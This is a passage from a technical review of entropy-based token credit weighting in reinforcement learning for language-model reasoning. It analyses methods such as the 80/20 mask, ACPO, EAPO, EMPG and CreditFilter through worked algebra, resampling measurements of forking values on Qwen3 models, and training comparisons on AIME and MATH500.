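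If each prefix had its own parameters, a non-negative credit gap could never lower the chance of success in a small enough step. This guarantee fails in a real network, where one parameter affects the probabilities at many prefixes. Suppose raising a parameter by one unit improves success by 1 through its effect at prefix A and reduces it by 2 through its effect at prefix B. Uniform credit sums these to −1 and lowers the parameter, which improves success, whereas a mask that keeps only A raises the parameter and reduces success. Updates at other prefixes also move the logits at prefixes with zero weight, which changes their entropy.

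Uncertainty can therefore rise or fall far from the tokens that a rule selects. The shift may be systematic if uncertain and confident prefixes tend to move shared parameters in different directions. But it depends on how the network generalises, and the update contains no term for producing it. We can't tell from the algebra how large these shifts are in practice.

### An additive bonus works only through its cap

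Cheng and colleagues add entropy to the advantage instead of multiplying by it. Without the cap, their bonus would add 0.4H to both c₊ and c₋ and leave the credit gap unchanged. The bonus would then act as an additional baseline and have no effect on the average update, however uncertain the prefix.

The cap changes the result because it limits the bonus to half the size of the advantage, and correct and wrong responses usually have advantages of different sizes. For example, a prefix with an entropy of 1.03 nats has an uncapped bonus of 0.412. If the pass rate is 1/4, a correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and a cap of 0.87, so it gets the full bonus and its credit is 2.14. A wrong response has an advantage of −0.58, so the cap cuts its bonus to 0.29 and its credit is −0.29. The cap therefore widens the gap between the two credits from 2.31 to 2.43. The table repeats the calculation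 for other pass rates.

| Pass rate | Credit if correct, without and with bonus | Credit if wrong, without and with bonus | Credit gap, without and with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2.65 → 3.06 | −0.38 → −0.19 | 3.02 → 3.25 |
| 1/4 | 1.73 → 2.14 | −0.58 → −0.29 | 2.31 → 2.43 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 → 1.41 | −1.00 → −0.59 | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| 3/4 | 0.58 → 0.87 | −1.73 → −1.32 | 2.31 → 2.19 |
| 7/8 | 0.38 → 0.57 | −2.65 → −2.23 | 3.02 → 2.80 |

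On average, the rule speeds up learning at uncertain prefixes of hard prompts and slows it down at those of easy prompts. At pass rates of 1/4 and 3/4, the change is about 5% in the example and can't exceed 25% at any entropy. Below 0.72 nats, neither cap binds at these pass rates, so the bonus has no average effect. At least four fifths of the tokens in the Qwen3-8B responses behind the 80/20 mask fall below that level.

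A bonus that averages zero still adds noise, which can lower entropy. Suppose two interchangeable tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and an update adds 0.05 to whichever one the policy sampled. The average probabilities stay at 0.5, but either outcome leaves probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.688 nats. Yet in the training runs of Yeo and colleagues, the rule of Cheng and colleagues ended with the highest entropy of the methods they compared. No term in the average update would explain this, and this kind of noise would lower entropy. The remaining possible explanations are effects that the derivation leaves out, mainly shared parameters, clipping and repeated updates on one batch.

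### Weights that depend on the sampled token

The baseline argument fails when two tokens at the same prefix can receive different weights. Let w(a) be a detached weight for token a, p the prompt's pass rate and σ the standard deviation of its rewards. The average credit for token a is w(a) × (Q(a) − p)/σ, which splits into

w(a) × (Q(a) − V)/σ + w(a) × (V − p)/σ

The first part is zero when all tokens at the prefix are equally good. The second part remains whenever the response is going better or worse than usual for the prompt, and it favours tokens based only on their weight.

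For surprisal, w(a) is −log π(a), and the second part has a simple form. The gradient of token entropy, which Xie and colleagues write out, is −Σ log π(a) ∇π(a). The second part therefore adds

(V − p)/σ × ∇H

to the average update. This term is a self-referential incentive, even though the code detaches the weight. It raises entropy at prefixes where success is more likely than the prompt's average and lowers it where success is less likely.

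Suppose the tokens "so", "thus" and "hence" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and are all equally good. The pass rate p is 1/4, and the response has reached a prefix where the chance of success V is 1/2. The weight moves the three logits by −0.10, +0.03 and +0.07, which makes the choice more even although it doesn't affect success. At a prefix where V is 0.1, the same term would make the choice less even. The chance of success neither rises nor falls on average as the policy writes, so V − p averages zero across all the prefixes at a given position, and the term has no fixed overall direction. A critic that estimated V accurately at every prefix would remove the term.

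Adding a detached surprisal bonus, β × (−log π(a)), to the advantage pushes the policy towards uncertainty at every position, whatever the outcome. On average, it contributes β × ∇H at each prefix, which is the same gradient that the traditional entropy bonus adds. Surprisal and entropy have the same average at a prefix, and swapping one for the other takes a small code change, but an uncapped entropy term added to the advantage with a stop-gradient has no average effect on the policy.

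Two published methods distinguish between tokens at the same prefix. STARE adjusts advantages by quantiles of surprisal, according to Zhao and colleagues' reproduction of it, and Lv and colleagues use a relative surprisal index. Both methods use thresholds, so their extra term is not exactly ∇H, but the same split applies.

### Weights that depend on later tokens

A token's entropy rank within its response depends on the entropy of the other tokens. Choosing a token influences which tokens follow, so it can also influence that token's own weight.

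Suppose the policy chooses between X, which leads to mostly confident text, and Y, which leads to more hesitant text. The prefix has the same entropy in both cases, but that entropy ranks in the top 5% of the response after X and only in the top 25% after Y. CreditFilter, without its safeguards, then gives these weights:

| Token | Entropy rank | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
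| X | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Y | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

When both tokens have a 1/2 chance of success on a prompt with a pass rate of 1/4, X receives an average credit of 0.39 and Y receives 0.07, so training favours X. If both have a 1/10 chance instead, the credits are −0.28 and −0.12, so training favours Y. The rule therefore favours confident continuations when a response is going well and uncertain ones when it is going badly, even if the choice doesn't affect the answer.

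Zhao and colleagues address the backward-looking nature of ranks with what they call the rank look-ahead assumption. Its purpose is to support their claim about which weight best estimates a token's contribution. A correct answer is evidence that the sampled token helped. On average, they show, the token changed the probability of success by

forking value / V if the answer was right

−forking value / (1 − V) if it was wrong

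For example, if two equally likely tokens have success probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, V is 0.5 and the forking value is 0.0625. On average, three out of four correct answers come from the better token, so the average change over correct answers is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.125, which matches the formula.

These averages condition on the prefix and the outcome, but CreditFilter's weight also uses the rank. The averages still apply under the look-ahead assumption, which is that, given the prefix and the outcome, neither the response length nor the number of later tokens with higher entropy adds information about how much the current token changed the chance of success.

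Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption with a regression on the untrained policy. When they pooled the top 2.5% of ranks, they found no departure from it beyond sampling error. In finer bands, they found a departure only in the top 0.25% of correct responses. Accounting for that departure would raise the top 2.5%'s share of ideal credit from 25% to 28%, so the assumption is close to accurate for its purpose.

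But the assumption does not make the weight neutral. In the example with X and Y, the assumption holds exactly because neither token changes the probability of success, yet CreditFilter still favours one of them. The weight would be neutral only if the choice of token did not affect the rank, given the prefix and the outcome. Zhao and colleagues don't claim this, and they note that their criterion doesn't keep the gradient estimate unbiased.

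EAPO's division by the response mean more consistently favours tokens that lead to confident text. In a correct response, confident later text lowers the mean of 4^h, which raises the current token's weight. In a wrong response, confident later text raises the mean of 4^(−h), which reduces the current token's share of the penalty.

As a rough estimate of this effect, suppose a maximally uncertain prefix (h = 1) comes early in a long response, where every other token has h = 0 or h = 1. After X, a fifth of the tokens have h = 1; after Y, two fifths do. In correct responses, X has a weight of 2.50 and Y has 1.82. In wrong responses, the weights are 0.29 and 0.36. If each token leads to a correct answer a quarter of the time, in line with the prompt's pass rate, X receives an average credit of 0.96 and Y receives 0.63. The difference of 0.32 is not small, but few tokens change the uncertainty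 of everything after them this much. For most tokens, the mean weight hardly changes, so the difference in credit is close to zero. Yeo and colleagues divide by the mean to keep the total credit of each response constant, and don't discuss this effect.

Batch-wide quantities depend only weakly on any one response, because each response is a small part of a large batch. The 80/20 mask's threshold and EAPO's percentiles are therefore nearly constant. EMPG's scale is less safe to treat as constant, because a single extreme step can set it.

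### Differentiable weights and ACPO's factor

If an objective multiplies the weight w, the advantage A and the probability ratio, and w has no stop-gradient, the gradient at the start of an update includes the extra term A × ∇w. Averaged over tokens and outcomes, this term is (V − p)/σ × ∇w. For an entropy weight, that average equals the extra term from a detached surprisal weight, so training again raises uncertainty where a response is going well and lowers it where the response is going badly.

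When a method weights successes and failures in opposite ways, the sign of this gradient term no longer depends on whether the response is correct. In ACPO, the weight on a correct response grows with δ, which is one minus the probability of the most likely token, and the weight on a wrong response shrinks as δ grows. The objective therefore increases with δ in both cases, because correct responses add more to it and wrong responses subtract less. On its own, this term always lowers the probability of the most likely token.

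Xie and colleagues calculate how large this push is. Their objective passes the probability ratio ρ through a smooth gate f and multiplies the result by a credit weight c. Leaving out the advantage, the product rule gives

∇[f(ρ) × c] = c × f′(ρ) × ρ × ∇log π(a) + f(ρ) × ∇c

At the start of an update ρ is 1, and for positive advantages the gate has a value of 2 and a slope of 1. When the sampled token is also the most likely one, its probability is 1 − δ, so

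∇δ = −(1 − δ) × ∇log π(a)

The gradient of δ points exactly against the ordinary update. For a correct response, the weight c = 1 + δ then gives a total factor of

(1 + δ) − 2(1 − δ) = 3δ − 1

This factor is negative whenever δ is below 1/3, that is, when the policy gives its most likely token a probability above 2/3. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the factor is −0.7, so a correct answer would make that token less likely even though the weight, 1.1, is positive. ACPO instead uses the weight 2 + δ, which gives a factor of 3δ, or 0.3 in this example, and can't reverse the update. The size of the offset depends on the gate, whose value at the start is 2. With a plain probability ratio, which starts at 1, the weight 1 + δ would be enough to keep the factor, 2δ, from going negative.

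Xie and colleagues also tested Shannon entropy, divided by the highest value in their sample (3.85 nats), and found that its gradient could reverse the update at confident tokens even with an offset of 2. This happens because the gradient of entropy can be longer than that of the sampled token's log probability, whereas the gradient of δ never is. For example, if the model is choosing between two tokens and the sampled one has a probability of 0.99, the total factor is about 2.01 − 2.36 = −0.35 with the entropy weight, compared with +0.03 with δ.

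A different reversal can occur when the policy samples a token other than its most likely one. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the policy samples the second, and the answer is wrong. The weight 1 − δ equals the first token's probability, so differentiating through it pushes that probability down and the sampled token's probability up. The ordinary penalty pushes the sampled token's logit down by 0.26, but the weight's gradient pushes it up by about 0.48 (the gate for wrong responses starts at about 1.9). The sampled token therefore becomes more likely even though the answer was wrong, which is why ACPO detaches δ for such tokens.

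Putting the pieces together gives a result that Xie and colleagues don't state. At the start of an update, every token in a correct response has a factor of 3δ and every token in a wrong response has one of about 3(1 − δ), whether or not the token was the favourite. These factors depend only on the prefix and the outcome, so the baseline argument applies again, with a credit gap of

3 × [δ × A₊ + (1 − δ) × |A₋|]

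where A₊ and A₋ are the advantages of correct and wrong responses. At a pass rate of 1/4 this is 2.08 for δ = 0.1 and 3.46 for δ = 0.5. ACPO thus contains a differentiable incentive towards uncertainty, but its other weights cancel that incentive almost exactly. A small remainder comes from the gate for wrong responses, whose settings give a coefficient of 2.905 for the favourite token instead of 3, so the favourite escapes about 3% of the blame.

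The cancellation weakens once ρ moves away from 1. Xie and colleagues show that, in a correct response, the opposing gradient grows relative to the ordinary one as the favourite becomes more likely than it was when the policy generated the response. They describe this as a tendency to damp further growth, not a guarantee of stability. For instance, if a token's probability rises from 0.75 to 0.90, the opposing part grows from 1.50 to about 1.67, and the total factor falls from 0.75 to about 0.43.

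### EMPG's bonus for a confident next step

The second part of EMPG gives the current step a bonus of ζ × exp(−h), where h is the rescaled entropy of the next step. Like the bonus of Cheng and colleagues, it is added to the advantage, but it isn't a baseline, because the agent's action affects the next situation and how confident the policy will be in it.

Suppose an agent chooses between two equally likely actions that lead to success equally often. Its next step is the most confident in the batch (h = 0) after action X and the least confident (h = 1) after action Y. At ζ = 0.05, the bonuses are 0.050 and 0.018, which average 0.034. The expected update therefore raises the logit of X by 0.5 × (0.050 − 0.034), or about 0.008, and lowers that of Y by the same amount. Subtracting a batch average from all advantages doesn't change the difference between the bonuses. The task reward doesn't counteract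 this effect, so repeated updates continue to shift probability towards X.

The bonus can also outweigh a real difference in success. With a pass rate of 1/4 and an average step weight of 1, each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.023 to the credit, so the difference of 0.032 between the bonuses offsets an advantage of about 1.4 percentage points for Y. At ζ = 0.1, the other value that Wang, Liu and colleagues use, the bonuses offset 2.7 points. These effects are modest, but unlike sampling noise, they don't average out over many responses.

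Wang, Liu and colleagues intend this effect, calling the bonus an intrinsic motivation that should guide agents away from confusing situations. Their appendix derives it as the gradient of an expected "clarity reward", which depends on the policy's entropy and therefore on its parameters. The full gradient would include another term that makes the policy more confident once it reaches the next situation, but the derivation holds the reward fixed, so EMPG's update omits that term. The update also credits only the step immediately before, not the earlier steps that made the situation possible. The incentive is therefore to choose actions that lead to situations where the policy is confident, not to become more confident in a given situation, although shared parameters may make the two hard to separate.

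Rescaling within the batch also means the incentive applies only to relative confidence. If every step's entropy fell by half, h and all the bonuses would stay the same.

The bonus matters most when all of a prompt's attempts succeed or all fail. GRPO's advantages are then zero, but EMPG still adds the bonus, so only the policy's own confidence distinguishes one step from another. DAPO discards such groups, which removes this case, but the incentive remains in all other groups.

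## Resampling tests of whether uncertain tokens decide the outcome

Rules that favour uncertain tokens assume that these tokens determine whether the answer is correct. Resampling can test this assumption. Researchers cut a response at some position, keep the prefix fixed, and have the policy generate many continuations. If most continuations that begin with one token end correctly and most that begin with another fail, the choice of token at that position matters. If the success rates are equal, the choice doesn't affect correctness, even if the policy was very uncertain.

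Bigelow and colleagues used resampling to identify forking tokens, and Lin and colleagues used it to find critical tokens in wrong solutions. Zhao and colleagues note that both groups resampled individual responses. A weighting rule requires a broader measurement of how much the outcome depends on the choice of token, on average, at each level of uncertainty.

### Three choices and their forking values

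With Q(a) again as the probability of a correct answer after token a, and V as its average, the forking value is

ν = Σ π(a) × (Q(a) − V)²

When the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, and their success rates differ by d, the fork probability is 2p(1 − p) and the fork consequence is d²/2. Their product, the forking value, is p(1 − p)d². The table applies these formulas to three choices.

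| Choice | Probabilities | Success rates | Entropy (nats) | Fork probability | Fork consequence | Forking value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad method | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Two synonyms | 0.50, 0.50 | equal | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident error | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.006 |

Entropy doesn't distinguish a choice between the two methods from a choice between the two synonyms. The confident error has the same fork consequence as the choice of method, but its forking value is 25 times smaller because the policy picks the better token only 1% of the time.

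There can be much to gain at a position with a small forking value. Always picking the better token would raise the success rate from 0.50 to 0.90 for the two methods, and from about 0.11 to 0.90 for the confident error. The forking value measures how much the policy's own choices make the outcome vary, and a policy that almost always makes the same mistake produces little variation. Training on sampled responses can miss such mistakes for the same reason. If eight responses all reach the position of the confident error, the chance that at least one contains the better token is about 8%.

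### The measurements on Qwen3-8B-Base

Chance differences between success rates inflate forking values estimated from continuations. Suppose two synonyms are equally likely, each leads to a correct answer half the time, and researchers sample eight continuations from each. Putting the observed success rates into the formula gives 0.016 on average, although the true value is zero. Actual forking values turn out to be smaller than this error. Zhao and colleagues correct for the bias by replacing each squared success rate with the share of pairs of different continuations in which both succeed. The corrected estimates are right on average, but individual ones are noisy and can be negative.

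The experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base, a model trained to predict text but not yet trained to solve problems for reward. It tested 24 positions from each of 294 correct and 672 wrong responses. Each position was branched on the sampled token and the three most likely alternatives, and each branch was continued eight times. In correct responses, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for half of the forking value, and the top 20% accounted for 68%. In wrong responses, the top 20% accounted for 63%.

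In the top 2.5% of ranks, where the policy is most uncertain, the four branches covered only 69% of the probability in correct responses and 48% in wrong ones. The estimates also added up to two or three times V(1 − V), the total that the theory requires, so their distribution over ranks is more trustworthy than their size. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a larger version that also sampled from the remaining tokens and continued each branch 48 times, which took 3.58 million continuations and almost 3 billion tokens. In this version, the top 20% of ranks held 62% of the forking value in correct responses and 82% in wrong ones.

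Much of this concentration follows arithmetically from the fact that two draws from a confident distribution rarely differ, so a confident position can't have a large forking value. If we add up the fork probabilities that Zhao and colleagues list for each band of ranks, the top 20% holds about 75% of the total in correct responses and 59% in wrong ones. These shares use no information about success, yet they are close to the shares of forking value in the four-branch measurement.

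Only resampling can measure the fork consequence. It was roughly constant between the top 2.5% and the top 20% of ranks, about twice that level between the top 0.5% and the top 2.5%, and six times that level in the top 0.25%, which is about two tokens per response. In correct responses, the typical (root-mean-square) difference in the chance of success between two different draws was about 14 percentage points in the top 0.25% and under 6 points for ranks between 2.5% and 20%. In wrong responses, these differences were about 6 and 2.5 points.

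The forking values along a response add up on average to V(1 − V), which never exceeds 0.25. A single value of 0.16 would account for most of that, so a fork as sharp as the choice between a good and a bad method must be rare. The measured average in the top 0.25% of correct responses is 0.008. That average may combine a few sharp forks with many harmless choices, and the rank alone doesn't separate them.

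Zhao and colleagues also use the measurements to test how well a weighting rule follows the forking value, comparing the two across ranks with a squared cosine that equals 1 when they are proportional. Uniform credit scores 0.21 for correct responses and 0.16 for wrong ones. A top-20% mask within each response scores 0.40 and 0.51, and the CreditFilter curve scores 0.61 and 0.64. Tripling the curve's weight on the top 0.25% would raise both scores to 0.79. Putting all the weight on the top 0.25% scores only 0.35 and 0.31, because most of the forking value lies outside those two tokens.

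### Uncertain wording and confident turns

Resampling takes too much compute to use at every training step, so methods that need less compute deal with the synonym problem in other ways. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which can both be likely next tokens even though the choice between them doesn't change the reasoning. Its method uses entropy only to pick candidate positions, then swaps in alternative tokens and generates continuations to see whether they matter. *TreeAdv* (2026), which builds trees of responses by branching at uncertain tokens, keeps a list of tokens where it never branches, such as spaces, brackets and formatting symbols, because these can also have high entropy.

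Other signals that take little compute can also pick out choices of wording. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* describes an experiment that leaves a response unchanged and recomputes its token probabilities twice, once with a hint that the answer is right and once with a hint that it is wrong. The large changes were mostly in the probabilities of words with easy substitutes, while those of words specific to the problem changed less. For most of the affected tokens, the probability moved in the same direction under both hints, so the changes didn't show which tokens had helped.

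The opposite error is to overlook an important token because the model was confident when it wrote it. *ARES* (2025) notes that "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even where they change the direction of an argument. The model may have been uncertain several tokens earlier, and the tokens it chose there may have already determined the change. Averaging entropy over a few neighbouring tokens identified reasoning-critical tokens better than single-token entropy did, but averaging over 16 to 32 tokens diluted the signal.

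Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, found that a vision-language model predicts many image-dependent tokens with confidence. They ran the model over the same response with the original image and with a noisy copy, then measured how much the next-token distribution changed at each position, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Of the 20% of tokens most sensitive to the image, 41% were not among the 20% with the highest entropy. Their explanation is that a clear image rules out alternatives. For example, a model that reads a length off a diagram may be nearly certain of the number because the diagram shows it.

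A random selection would have missed 80%, so the two rankings still overlap considerably. Sensitivity to the image is also only another proxy for a token's effect on the answer, since Jin and colleagues didn't test whether a different token would have changed it. But the example is plausible, because a misread number can make everything after it wrong. If the model misreads the number confidently, that token has a large effect and very little entropy, like the confident error in the table.

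### A ceiling on credit, without a direction

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* uses the hindsight distribution to state precisely what low entropy rules out. This distribution gives the probability that the policy chose each possible token at an earlier prefix, given whether the final answer was right. In the example with two methods, learning that the answer was right raises the probability of the good method from 50% to 90%. In the example with the confident error, it raises the probability of the better token from 1% to about 8%.

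The paper measures this shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Averaged over right and wrong answers, the divergence equals the mutual information between the token and the outcome, and the paper proves that this can't exceed the token entropy:

information about the outcome ≤ H

In the three examples, the information is 0.37 nats out of a maximum of 0.69 for the two methods, 0 out of 0.69 for the synonyms, and 0.017 out of 0.056 for the confident error. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar limit for the forking value, which is at most half the fork probability and therefore at most half the entropy.

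The reward has to determine which token to favour, because neither limit does. If the two methods swapped success rates, the entropy, the information and the forking value would all stay the same, but the correct update would be reversed.

The entropy ceiling also gives little basis for ranking uncertain tokens. An outcome that is either right or wrong can carry at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information. In the Qwen3-8B responses behind the 80/20 mask, the selected fifth of tokens all had an entropy above 0.672 nats, so their ceilings are practically the same. The theorem therefore supports giving little credit to very confident tokens, at least on average over the policy's choices, but not giving a token at 2 nats more credit than one at 0.7.

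### Going back to confident and uncertain stretches

Yeo and colleagues resampled stretches of text instead of branching on single tokens. For each of two base models, they chose 20 problems that the model had solved in 6 to 14 of 32 attempts, and took two correct and two wrong responses to each. They ignored the first and last fifth of each response and looked in the rest for two 32-token windows, one confident and one uncertain, that started at similar points. They then sampled 64 continuations from just before each window. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

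| Model | Original answer | From before the confident window | From before the uncertain window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | correct | 0.578 | 0.390 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | wrong | 0.070 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | correct | 0.625 | 0.418 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | wrong | 0.032 | 0.159 |

When a successful attempt was resampled from before an uncertain window, it was less likely to succeed again than when it was resampled from before a confident one. A failed attempt was more likely to succeed. Continuations from before an uncertain window also diverged sooner, with two of them sharing their first 4 to 7 tokens on average, compared with 28 to 30 from before a confident window.

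Yeo and colleagues take this as evidence for reinforcing uncertain successes and penalising confident failures, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It compares the chance of success at two different prefixes, whereas a forking value compares different tokens after the same prefix. The policy had originally solved these problems 19% to 44% of the time, and the success rates before uncertain windows are closer to that range than those before confident windows. The outcome was evidently less settled before the uncertain windows, but that doesn't show that the tokens in them decided it. If a window contained only hesitant wording, the chance of success could be 39% both before and after it, and the table would look the same. Resampling from the end of each window as well would show whether the chance of success changed within it.

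The results for wrong responses also vary between samples. When Yeo and colleagues drew new wrong responses for a follow-up, continuations from before confident windows succeeded 15.9% of the time for the smaller model and 10.5% for the larger one, compared with 7.0% and 3.2% in the original sample. The smaller model's new rate almost equals its original rate from uncertain windows, 16.3%. The follow-up didn't resample uncertain windows, whose success rate may also have been higher in the new sample, so there may still be a gap between the two kinds of window. With 40 wrong responses per model, the size of that gap is uncertain.

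In the same follow-up, inserting a short cue such as "Wait, let me reconsider this step" at the start of the confident window raised the success rates to 25.8% and 17.4%. Some of these failures therefore resemble the confident error in the earlier table, where a better continuation exists but the policy seldom samples it. The cue might also help at uncertain windows, so without a comparison the result doesn't show that confident windows have a special role in failure.

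*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) used sudden rises in entropy instead of the level of entropy. For problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style questions, it cut one response per problem at various points and resampled the rest. Cuts at the largest tenth of entropy jumps gave 0.63 distinct final answers per continuation, about 1.36 times as many as cuts at the smallest tenth. This links entropy to the answer, not only to the wording. But a position where continuations split between two wrong answers also counts as a branching point on this measure, although its forking value may be zero.

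### Uncertainty after a mistake

High entropy can also result from failure, as Xie and colleagues concluded from the rise in entropy after the first error. Their evidence is thin, because only eight of the 60 AIME problems they sampled had a usable mixture of right and wrong answers. With eight responses per problem, that left 64 responses, which gave 91 pairs when every correct response was matched with every wrong one to the same problem. Two language models proposed the location of each first error, and a person checked it.

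The resampling data of Zhao and colleagues fit the same account. In the most uncertain 2.5% of tokens, average entropy was 3.65 nats in wrong responses and 2.49 in correct ones, yet the forking value was 0.0011 in wrong responses and 0.0039 in correct ones. The wrong responses were thus more uncertain at these tokens, but the choice of token affected the outcome less. An early error would produce this pattern, because later choices can't change the outcome much once the answer is almost certain to be wrong. Hard problems would produce it too, since they account for more of the wrong responses and their chance of success has less room to vary.

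Larger comparisons confirm that wrong responses are often more uncertain, but they don't show where in a response the error occurred. *REWIND* (2026) reports that wrong responses had higher average entropy than right ones on 88% of the MATH500 questions that had both. On 56% of these questions, the difference was at least 70%. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), the direction of the difference depended on the agent software around the model. On a benchmark of questions about images, wrong attempts formed a long tail with low entropy when the model answered directly or worked through a program called OpenCode. With another program, ZeroClaw, wrong attempts had higher entropy than correct ones. Entropy in these tests covered only the most likely candidate tokens, so it may understate how uncertain the model was.

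When the uncertainty follows the error, the 80/20 mask assigns blame to tokens after the error. But the resampling data don't show that the confident tokens that ACPO and EAPO penalise include the error.

### Does a good policy hesitate only where nothing is at stake?

In theory, a policy that has learned its task well should be uncertain only where the choice of token doesn't affect the outcome. Those positions would then deserve the least credit, which is the opposite of what entropy weighting assumes.

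Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning makes this argument exact. It trains a policy to maximise its reward plus α times its entropy, where α sets how much randomness is worth. As *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023) derives, the best policy then satisfies

π(a) ∝ exp(advantage of a / α)

The policy gives two tokens of equal value equal probabilities, and when their values differ greatly it almost always picks the better one. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) uses this property to find the moments when a robot's choice matters. A policy with this property acts randomly where the action has little effect on the return and strongly favors the better actions where the effect is large, so low entropy marks the critical states.

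The table shows the relation for two tokens whose success rates differ by d, with α = 0.1 and equally random continuations.

| Difference d | Probability of the better token | Entropy (nats) | Fork consequence | Forking value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.005 | 0.0020 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.020 | 0.0042 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.045 | 0.0041 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.125 | 0.0017 |

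Under this relation, the fork consequence rises steadily as entropy falls. The forking value peaks in the middle, at about 0.29 nats, and falls to zero at maximum entropy, so ranking by entropy would put the choice that matters least at the top. The limiting case is the most random optimal policy, which, according to *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021), chooses uniformly among the equally good actions and never takes a worse one. Its forking values are all zero, so none of its uncertain choices affects the outcome.

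Even a policy that follows the relation exactly can be uncertain between tokens that differ in their chance of success, because the advantage includes expected future entropy. Suppose one token leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%, but the text after the second has 1 nat more entropy in total. With α = 0.1, the extra entropy adds 0.1 to the second token's value, which offsets the ten-point difference in success, so the policy gives both tokens a probability of 0.5. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a small environment in which this effect makes the policy prefer the worse option. The good route requires a precise action next, while every action on the bad route leads to the same poor result, so the policy can act randomly there without making the result worse. An algorithm that rewards entropy learned the bad route, while Proximal Policy Optimization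 learned the good one.

Language models need not follow the relation. A base model has learned to imitate text, so it is uncertain where texts vary, whether or not the variation affects an answer. GRPO rewards correct answers and has no term that spreads probability evenly over equally good tokens. The objection therefore has to be tested, and measuring the fork consequence does this directly. If the objection holds, the fork consequence should be lowest where entropy is highest.

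On Qwen3-8B-Base, the consequence is highest among the most uncertain tokens. The sixfold peak in the top 0.25% of ranks appears in both correct and wrong responses, which contradicts the objection for this model. The evidence is less clear lower in the ranking. In correct responses, the consequence was 0.0038 beyond the top 20% and 0.0016 between 2.5% and 20%, as the objection would predict. But the 95% interval for the 0.0038 figure runs from 0.0016 to 0.0073, and wrong responses showed the reverse. *CARL* (2025) estimated the entropy of an agent's whole actions and also found it clearly higher in the states it had identified as critical.

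The objection concerns well-trained policies, though, and the data for those are less favourable to entropy weighting. Zhao and colleagues repeated the four-branch measurement on several other models, including four Qwen3 models that had been trained further after the base stage. In these four, the average forking value in the top 10% of ranks was only 0.9 to 1.5 times that in the next 30%. Forks were about four to five times as likely in the top 10%, according to their fitted curves, so each fork there would have mattered less than half as much as one in the next 30%. This is the pattern we would expect if the objection were right. It did not appear in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had also had further training. Each of these results rests on 60 to 120 responses, and the forking values are uncertain enough that the pattern could be due to chance.

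## Training comparisons of token weighting

The resampling experiments measure how much a choice of token matters to a fixed policy. Researchers test whether token weights produce a better model by training the same model with and without them and comparing the scores. Most of these comparisons use competition mathematics. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Researchers usually sample 16 or 32 answers per problem and report the average accuracy. This reduces the noise from sampling, but the score still depends on which 30 problems are on the test.

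### The 80/20 mask on three model sizes

Wang, Yu and colleagues trained each of three Qwen3 base models twice on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with DAPO alone and once with DAPO plus the 80/20 mask. The table shows the scores in per cent, without and with the mask.

| Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
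| 14 billion | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| 32 billion | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

The AIME gains are 6 and 4 extra correct answers out of 480 for the smallest model, and 37 and 53 for the largest. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to benefit from the extra exploration. But the trend comes from one reported run per size and method, and in the repeated DAPO runs described below, changing only the order of the training problems moved the AIME 2024 score by up to 9 points.

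They also varied the share of tokens that the mask keeps. On the 8-billion-parameter model, keeping 10, 20 or 50% made little difference. Training only on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy clearly lowered the score, so confident tokens alone are evidently not enough. On the two larger models, keeping 10% did slightly worse than keeping 20%, and using all tokens did worse still. These results don't establish that entropy selects the right 20% of tokens. The natural control for that is to select tokens at random.

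The benefit on the 32-billion-parameter model extended to LiveCodeBench, a programming test, although the training data were mathematical. Llama-3.1-8B initially solved only about 1% of the training problems, so Wang, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions written by a Qwen3 model. The mask then beat DAPO on AIME 2024, but the researchers call this result less convincing because both methods scored so low.

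### CreditFilter against DAPO over three seeds

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the same set of problems for 400 steps, with 128 problems per step and 16 responses to each. They repeated the comparison with three data seeds, which set the order of the problems, and averaged the scores at steps 350, 375 and 400. The table shows DAPO's score followed by CreditFilter's.

| Data seed | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
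|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 83.0 → 87.6 | 24.4 → 33.8 | 17.7 → 27.7 |
| 300 | 85.8 → 83.1 | 25.6 → 27.8 | 19.2 → 21.7 |
| 400 | 66.0 → 87.2 | 16.3 → 36.0 | 13.1 → 27.9 |
| Mean | 78.3 → 86.0 | 22.1 → 32.6 | 16.7 → 25.8 |

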